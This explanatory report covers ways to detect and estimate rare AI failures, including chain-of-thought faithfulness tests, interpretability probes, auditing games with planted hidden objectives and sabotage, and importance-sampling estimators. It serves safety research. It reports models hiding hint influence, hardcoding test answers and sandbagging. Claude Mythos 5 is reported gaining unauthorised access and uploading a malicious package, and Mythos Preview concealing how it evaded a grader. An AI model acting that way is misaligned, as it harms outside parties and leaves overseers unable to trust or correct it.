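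Researchers often test explanations for omissions by planting a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should say so. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that invented a derivation to support the hinted answer. It also describes models that made a mistake in their written reasoning, corrected it without saying so and gave the right answer.

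Other tests alter the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several. A tester can ask for an answer before the model has reasoned, insert a mistake, or replace the reasoning with filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. This finding applies only to that answer, and the result can differ between tasks.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three newer reasoning models explained their answers substantially more faithfully than comparable models without reasoning training. But the study used only one type of hint and one set of questions, which is too narrow a basis for trusting an agent's account of a $50 million mistake. Claude Mythos 5 had poor reasons for believing that its real targets were simulated, which is another reason for caution, from a much more serious setting.

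A written reason can still suggest what to test. If the payments agent writes that it released a batch because the previous one had failed, the company can test whether a failed batch makes the agent release the next one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the danger is misplaced trust, because reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model decided.

### Testing a reason by changing the prompt

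The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the supposed cause and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this for language models. The system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the frequency of the behaviour. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

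In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. In another case, a model made up a file name when it used a software tool, because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model replied that the file was missing. A similar instruction could easily appear in the payments agent's prompt, where an invented account number would do much more harm than an invented file name.

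Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to test whether models could learn to explain themselves. Models trained to predict the effect of an edit on their own behaviour improved considerably, but did no better than other models trained on the same data, so they showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves. Open-ended explanations from models trained to write them helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. Success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues report that Hase and Potts's training method improved results by 35 percentage points with hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions.

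This approach works best for behaviour that occurs often once the right prompt is present. If the agent makes a severe error only once in 1,000 attempts at the same request, 30 responses have about a 3% chance of including it. Suppose the company finds such a request in a log from real use and suspects that a particular instruction causes the error. To have good evidence that removing the instruction lowers the error rate below one in 1,000, the company would need to see about 3,000 attempts without the error, which would cost $30 at one cent per attempt.

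## Looking inside a model for hidden failures

People can explain an error, or edit the prompt that caused it, only after someone has seen it. Testers may never see Model B make its $50 million mistake. But the network that will eventually make it already exists, so an inspector who can examine its internal workings might find the problem without waiting for a one-in-10-million event.

Inspectors mostly read a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These contain information the model has computed so far, such as the user's likely occupation.

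A model's activations depend on its input. If Model B confuses two batches only when a confirmation is missing and its account list is out of date, its activations during an ordinary refund may contain no trace of the problem. Inspection is more promising for finding a persistent tendency, such as a hidden goal, which the network may represent even when it does nothing harmful.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

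A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The company would collect some requests that Model B handles correctly and some on which it confuses batches, and record the activations h at one layer. It would then fit weights w and a constant b so that the following score is high for the failures and low for the rest:

P(failure | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If the probe also works on new requests, the layer contains information that separates the two groups. But the model might not use that information, and the probe may have learned to detect something that accompanies the failures, such as a missing confirmation, rather than the failures themselves. A probe that finds nothing may be reading the wrong layer, or the information may take a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Probes also need labelled examples, which nobody has for a failure that hasn't been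 discovered yet.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m·d_m, with most of the a's at zero

Here each d is a feature, each a is its strength, and c is a constant. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. An active feature labelled "duplicate payment" is a reason to look closer, but the label is a guess. If no such feature appears, the dictionary may lack it, because the autoencoder learns only from the texts in its training data. Concepts that are rare in that data are the most likely to be missing, which is a serious weakness in a search for rare failures.

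Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher averages the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction can influence the output, which a probe alone does not show. But a large α can also produce behaviour that the model would never show without steering. If nothing changes, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too small an α.

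Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer tool that describes activations in words in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild it from the description alone. The reward for a description is higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The descriptions often contain invented details, but themes that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for those.

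### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

To test whether such tools work, researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four human teams a language model that exploited biases in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. The language model's training data included invented research about 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide this. Three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden objective.

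When automated auditors later took over the task, their success depended on access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents and failed with one that was not. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating texts.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without that access, auditors who used the new descriptions found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions sometimes mentioned the invented research even on ordinary prompts, which supports the idea that a tendency can be visible before anything triggers it. But a version of the tool that read a later layer never mentioned the reward model, although it picked up individual biases.

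Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
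|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked just by prompting the model in new ways. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

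The value of internal tools also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the average by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points, whether the models had learned from documents or from example conversations.

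The auditor could easily find behaviours that appear in many answers, such as flattery, by chatting, but those that depend on a particular context were harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this by chatting, and no internal tool helped. Another behaviour, hostility to AI regulation, appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In one model, the auditor found it in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, in eight using a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 by asking the model to continue answers that a helper model had begun.

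The auditor sometimes missed a failure even when the autoencoder provided a useful clue. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into their code. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

Prompting has limits too. The UK AI Security Institute had one team build models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and studied ten ways of detecting them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where access to only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough.

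Averages can also hide what an audit has already found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor read the transcripts from an automated audit and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated audit alone exposed only one saboteur. It flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these barely affected the average over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

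### From planted failures to natural ones

An auditor in these experiments has advantages that a real auditor lacks. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behavior to find, and the auditor is not penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models, but only two, and their sabotaging models were not trained to hide.

Planting a failure may also leave marks that a natural failure would not. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a problem that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. The average success rate across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is closest to a naturally faulty model, so neither figure is a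 good estimate of an audit's chance of finding a real failure.

Natural failures could be easier to find than planted ones, because the planted models had learned to conceal their behaviour and there is no reason to expect Model B to conceal that it confuses two batches. But this confusion may not correspond to any goal or concept that a feature could represent, so success at finding hidden goals is poor evidence that the same methods would find mistakes of this kind.

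*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also raises the problem of how an auditor can know that an audit has found everything. Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what the audit should find, but in a real audit, a clean result could mean either that the model is sound or that the tools missed the fault.

### Internal evidence about Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic has used these tools on real failures. In one of the four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first treated the incident as closer to an operational failure, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its actions were reckless.

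Internal evidence played a small part in that change. The researchers examined 234 actions in which the model had called its surroundings simulated. In 44 (19%), descriptions of its activations suggested that the surroundings were real. Using a separate tool, the researchers found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions.

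Behavioural experiments gave clearer evidence. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the incident's tool outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but mostly failed to do so while pursuing its task.

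In June 2026, Anthropic reported evidence from inside the network that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions broke the rules. The evidence appeared in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The card still rated the alignment risk "very low", after Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had called it "low". In July, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in the UK cyber test. When Anthropic released the 5.1 models, it raised its assessment of the risk to "low", citing the recent incidents. Its tests before the release of Mythos 5 had not indicated misalignment this severe.

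Tools for looking inside a model have been more informative when the model leaves something out of its written reasoning. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the US research institute IST, describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview worked out how to keep a grader from detecting its actions but did not write this down, so someone who read only the transcript would have missed it.

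### False alarms among millions of requests

Suppose the payments company uses a probe to check every request. The probe catches 99% of catastrophic errors and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless requests. With failure rate p, detection rate s and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are genuine is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For Model B, this is about one in 10,000. The company would get about 10,000 false alarms a year and an average of one genuine alarm.

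Real detectors can do much worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, their method flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had probably detected the topic rather than the awareness. A detector of wrong payments could similarly flag customers who ask for help with a wrong payment. At a 4% rate, the company would have 400,000 false alarms a year, though a sample of 50 is too small to estimate the rate precisely.

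Checking false alarms may still be worth the cost. If an employee can check one for $5, checking 10,000 a year costs $50,000, compared with an expected loss of $50 million. Even 400,000 would cost only $2 million. The greater danger is that someone who has dismissed 27 false alarms a day for months will also dismiss the real one.

A lightweight first check can reduce the work for a more careful second one. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts this way, although it scanned text rather than activations. The first check still left about 2.3 million transcripts to review for each incident found. Natural-language descriptions of activations would have to be used at a late stage, because Anthropic considers them too resource-intensive for large-scale monitoring.

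The company would also have to verify the probe's error rates. To show that the probe catches at least 90% of catastrophic errors, the company would need to test it on about 29 examples and have it catch every one, and Model B produces only about one a year. Engineers could create more examples by injecting the faults that cause the error, but only for a failure mode they already know about.

### From a feature to a failure rate

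Even a reliable detector does not give a failure rate. Let A mean that a suspicious feature is active and F that the agent makes the catastrophic error. Then

P(F) = P(A) × P(F | A) + P(not A) × P(F | not A)

Suppose the feature is active on one request in 100,000, and the agent makes the error on 1% of those requests. The first part of the sum is then one in 10 million. The company can estimate P(A) from its traffic and P(F | A) by testing requests that activate the feature. It still needs ordinary tests to estimate the rate of errors that occur without the feature. If a million of those tests produced no errors, that rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is 30 times as large as the part the company has measured.

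The strength of an internal signal can't replace these measurements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that detecting evaluation awareness in 20% of cases with their method does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They flag a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens shows awareness, so checking a different number of tokens would give a different rate. Other researchers try to compute probabilities from activations, or use steering to make rare outputs common enough to count.

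Defenders of internal inspection can reply that a developer can repair a fault without knowing how often it causes failures. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data they could correct, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

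This is a good argument for using internal tools to decide what to test and repair, but it is weaker when the cause of a failure remains unclear. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but more alignment training reduced such reasoning in a separate test. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce a problem without fully understanding it. Whether or not the cause is known, the developer still has to test the repaired model to learn how often it fails.

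## Estimating the probability of a rare output

Ordinary testing is a slow way to measure how often a repaired model still fails, especially when the failure is as rare as Model B's worst error. Several newer methods can measure this with far fewer tests. Most make the failure more common, measure its rate under those conditions, and use the result to calculate its rate in the original model. However, researchers have checked most of these methods only on failures much more common than Model B's.

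### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. The requests used none of the tricks people use to get around safety training. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and a judge model labelled them.

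| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B when each request had only a few tries, but worse after 1,000.

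The last column counts requests rather than answers. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, even though the model refuses nearly every time. A risk manager therefore needs to know the probability of a harmful answer to each request as well as the share of requests that ever fail. Estimating that probability by counting requires many answers, and this experiment took more than 3 million per model.

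### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a second model that fails more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x, and q(x) the probability that the second model, called the sampling model, gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The failure rate of the original model is then

P(harm) = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

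The second sum is an average over outputs of the sampling model. A tester can therefore draw k outputs from that model and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the output's weight, which corrects for how much more often the sampling model produces that output than the original model does. The tester can calculate the weight because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. The estimate is correct on average as long as the sampling model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

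Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the sampling model does so 10% of the time. If the sampling model makes every harmful answer 1,000 times more likely, each has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers should contain about 50 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The number of harmful answers varies by chance, so the typical relative error is

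√((1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 500)) ≈ 13%

Plain sampling would need about 556,000 answers to be as precise, or 1,100 times as many.

The same calculation works for inputs. In the earlier example, Model B fails when a confirmation is missing (one request in 1,000) and the account list is out of date (one in 10,000). The company could run 1,000 tests in which each fault occurs half the time, so that about 250 tests have both. Each of those 250 tests has a weight of (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2), or four in 10 million. If Model B fails in all 250, the estimate is one in 10 million, with a relative error of about 5%. The estimate covers only failures with this trigger, and it is wrong if the two faults tend to occur together.

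### Choosing a sampling model

Angell and colleagues made their sampling models by steering the original model's activations towards harmful answers. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these may be ones the original model would hardly ever give. To stay closer to the original, the researchers blended the two models' token probabilities, or used the steered model for the start of an answer and the original for the rest. They chose the settings by testing combinations on a tenth of the requests.

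With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling requires. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make things up, and it saved the most samples where such answers were rare.

The tester needs access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage. Their formula for longer exchanges multiplies the weights from each of the model's turns, but they have not tried it on agents.

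### Uneven weights and missed failures

A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 1,100 in the worked example. That example assumed equal weights, which real sampling models do not achieve. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the share of the sampling model's outputs that fail, then

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × k)

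Here D is the variance of the failing outputs' weights divided by the square of their mean, so it measures how uneven the weights are. D is zero in the worked example, but it would be 49 if the standard deviation of the weights were seven times their mean. The relative error with 500 samples would then rise from 13% to about 100%, and the saving would fall from a factor of 1,100 to a factor of 20.

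A sampling model can also miss a type of failure almost completely. Suppose 60% of the original model's harmful answers are of one type and 40% are of another. The sampling model produces the first type in 10% of its answers, but the second in only one in a million. The harmful answers in a sample of 500 will almost certainly all be of the first type. Their weights will all be equal, so the estimate will look precise, but it will be 40% too low.

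About one sample in 2,000 will include an answer of the second type. That answer has a weight of 40, which raises the estimate to about 8%, or 800 times the true rate. These rare overestimates keep the method correct on average, but they don't help a tester who has only one sample.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimated how often a model writes code with particular security flaws. One flaw appeared in about 1.2 of every 10,000 programs. The sample from the altered model contained none of the faulty programs from the direct count, and two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low. In another case with no overlap, one estimate was 11 times too high. When the altered model reproduced at least 90% of the failures, the importance-sampling estimates were all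 within a factor of 1.6 of the direct count. But an assessor can't check this overlap without the direct count, which the method is meant to replace.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also measure how the failure rate changes between a less safe model and the original, instead of reweighting outputs. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended Qwen 3 4B with a less safe version in varying proportions. As the blend approached the original, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in a roughly straight line while the rate was below 50%. If three equally spaced blends gave harmful answers 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, and the original was two more steps away, extending the line would give an estimated rate of one in 100,000 for the original.

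Pernice and Aranguri took requests that had drawn no harmful answer in 100 tries and tested how well the method could separate those that drew at least one in 100,000 tries from those that drew none. It matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. The "30×" in the title refers to this saving, not to the accuracy of the probability estimates. The method also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they sampled directly from the less safe version, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. They acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

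The ALE method of Reichherzer and colleagues needs labels at only one point on the line. It starts with two versions of a model, from before and after training that made a failure rarer. The tester reverses the effect of that training, and continues past the earlier version until the failure is common. A scan without any labels helps to choose where to measure. The tester then labels about 1,000 outputs at that point. The token probabilities of the failing outputs show how quickly they become less likely on the way back, and this gives the slope s:

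log P(target) ≈ log P(measured) − s × distance

In one case, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a point 5.5 steps from the safer model. With a slope of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the safer model's estimated failure probability would be about three in 100,000. With a slope of 1.8, it would be about six in a million, five times lower. Over a long distance, a small error in the slope therefore changes the estimate a lot.

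Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. In the more complex coding tasks, the two largest errors were estimates about eight times too low and five times too high. ALE did better than importance sampling where the altered model missed some types of failure, and usually did worse where that model reproduced nearly all of them. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one model, Qwen3-8B.

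### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which engineers have long used to estimate the chance that a structure will fail, approaches a rare event in stages. If the events F₁, F₂ and so on are progressively closer to failure, and the last one, Fₘ, is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

A tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into stages that are each more likely. At each stage, the tester keeps the cases that came closest to failure and creates new variants of them. If there are five stages, and each has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the failure rate is one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate this low would take about 100,000 samples with this method. Plain sampling would need about 10 million for a relative error of 10%.

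The method needs a score that rises as failure gets closer. The size of the largest wrong payment would be a poor score for Model B, as it would be in adaptive stress testing, because the $50 million error is sudden. SCARCE instead learns a score from a neural network's internal representations of failures and normal cases.

Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a million slightly altered copies of each image to find the true error rate. That rate averaged four in 1,000, and SCARCE's estimates were typically off by about one in 100,000. An older form of subset simulation gave more than twice the true rate.

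Their results for language models are weaker evidence, though they look just as good. The researchers measured how often deliberate attacks succeeded, typically 5% to 25% of the time, and multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. The rates of one in 10,000 or less therefore came from multiplication, not from counting rare failures. SCARCE's estimates differed from these reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after the researchers recalibrated the method with new labelled examples.

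SCARCE also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Under its assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true value. This limits overestimates, but a risk manager mainly needs protection against underestimates.

Weighted ensemble sampling is a related method that copies promising partial outputs and divides each one's weight among its copies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares it with the method of Angell and colleagues, using the same number of samples. One of the reference rates, 1.24 in 100,000, comes from about a million plain samples that included only about 13 failures, so this rate has a relative error of about 28%.

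### Training a sampling model without failing examples

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to steer a model and choose its settings, but for a very rare failure there may be none. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to do something related to the failure that is easier to measure, and penalise it for drifting too far from the original. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, they suggest rewarding any attempt to issue the delete command. This will also produce many harmless attempts, but those only waste samples. A reward that leaves out an important route to the failure is worse, because the penalty cannot bring that route back.

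They call the method iterative unalignment and tested it mainly on whether a particular token appears in a short text. This event is harmless, but its probability is known. The model calculates the token's probability at every step, even when it chooses another token, so ordinary runs give precise reference rates down to one in a billion.

For texts of 50 tokens and rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even with training included, the method used over 800 times less computing on average. For more common events, training takes more computing than it saves. When the event was three words appearing in a given order, which happened in about one in 10,000 texts, the method used more than twice as much computing as plain sampling.

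These tests used GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, both far smaller than today's leading models. Rewarding a model for using a word is also much easier than rewarding it for getting closer to an unknown payment error. But the comparison shows how hard the search can be. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly makes small changes to an output and keeps those that move towards the event. With this method, they found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

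### Estimates that need no failing example

The methods above all require an example of the failure, even if only from an altered model. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center argued that finding one might be impossible for some catastrophic failures, especially if a model deliberately behaves well when its input looks like a test. It proposed estimating the probability from the network's structure instead. Suppose an action is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active one time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability can be calculated without an example, as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

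More generally, the researchers would describe the activations in one layer by a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. They would then calculate the resulting distribution in the next layer, and so on to the output. The method's weakness is that a simple distribution can miss dependence between faults. If every outdated account list also came with a missing confirmation, Model B's two faults would coincide 1,000 times as often as if they were independent.

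Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. One method split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

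Later work has made the comparison less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which an assessor would not have. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and estimated zero, while the method that assumes independence tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu applied a staged method like subset simulation to the activations. It did best in the one- and four-layer models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more, the method that assumes independence could do best. An assessor of catastrophic risk would probably also prefer overestimates, since a false zero could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

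A more recent paper from the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), reports that a method using no samples is much more efficient than sampling. But the method applies to simple, untrained networks with random weights, so it is still far from being usable on a working language model.

### The smallest rates checked so far

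| Method | Smallest rate checked against a reference | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| SCARCE | About 4 in 1,000, on average | Misread digits |
| Importance sampling with steering (Angell and colleagues) | About 1 in 10,000 | Harmful answers |
| ALE | A few in 100,000 | Security flaws in short code |
| Extrapolation between two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | About 1 in 100,000 | Sorting of harmful requests, not accuracy of rates |
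| Iterative unalignment | About 1 in a billion | Tokens in short texts |
| Estimates from activations (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | About 1 in a billion | Next tokens in very small models |

The one-in-a-billion results differ in reliability. Yang and colleagues calculated their rarest reference rates to within about 1%. In Wu and Hilton's test, an event with a rate of one in a billion would have occurred only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

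Model B's error occurs once in 10 million requests, and the company's limit is one in a billion. Researchers have checked estimation methods at such rates only for single-token outputs from small models. Nobody has shown that these methods work for an agent that handles payments.

A method can still produce estimates far below the range where it has been checked. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer five times in a trillion. Too few responses can feasibly be sampled to confirm this estimate by counting. It also applies only to that exact wording. When they had another model reword the request in 25 ways, the estimate for the worst version was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. They also use their estimates to predict the risk from requests they have not tested, which requires further assumptions about what users will ask.

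### When the judge is wrong

An estimated failure rate also depends on the judge that labels the outputs. As with the probe for wrong payments, false alarms can far outnumber real failures. If the true rate is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, about 99% of its flags are false. A tester who counts every flag as a failure will overestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

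Repeated sampling gives such a judge many chances to make a mistake. With 10,000 tries per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. The judge that Angell and colleagues used was probably more accurate, since it found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests from Olmo-3-7B. But some of the failures they reported could still be false alarms.

False alarms can still inflate the estimate when importance sampling is used. In the worked example, a harmless answer has an average weight of about 1.1, compared with 0.001 for a harmful one. If one of the 500 answers were harmless but wrongly flagged as harmful, the estimate would rise from one in 10,000 to more than 20 in 10,000. A person should therefore check any flagged output with an unusually large weight.

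If the tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a standard correction is available. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flag rate is

flag rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

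If a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, and flags 6.4% of all outputs, the corrected failure rate is 5%. The tester has to estimate the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate from outputs that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reporting a confidence interval, and shows how to divide the labelling effort to make the interval as narrow as possible.

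The correction works well for common failures but is unreliable for very rare ones. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the false-alarm rate f is one in 10,000, a 1% error in estimating f is as large as the failure rate. To estimate f that precisely, people would have to label about 100 million harmless outputs. The flag rate can also fall below the estimate of f by chance, which makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different task, reports zero in such cases. For a catastrophic failure, a reader could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

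A judge that misses most failures causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that evaluated AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect it should have found. In one test it flagged nothing, so the correction had no flagged cases to use. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%, though this range is only a rough illustration.

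The correction is also unstable when s and f are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A company that reuses s and f for a new model has to assume that the judge treats both models' outputs alike, which is doubtful if the new model fails in new ways.

Human review is more practical when flags are rare. In the one-in-a-million example, checking the roughly 101 flags per million outputs at $5 each would cost about $500, but it would not find failures that the judge missed. Where possible, it is better to define the failure so that ordinary software can detect it, as Reichherzer and colleagues did by running tests on the code. The payments company could compare each test payment with the correct account and amount instead of using a language model as a judge.

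## Forecasting failures in use and checking the forecast

The failure rate that the company measures on its test requests may not hold for the 10 million requests its customers will send next year. The company can forecast failures in those requests by extrapolating from the riskiest test requests, or by replaying recent real requests through the new model. After release, it can compare the forecast with how often the model actually fails.

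### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

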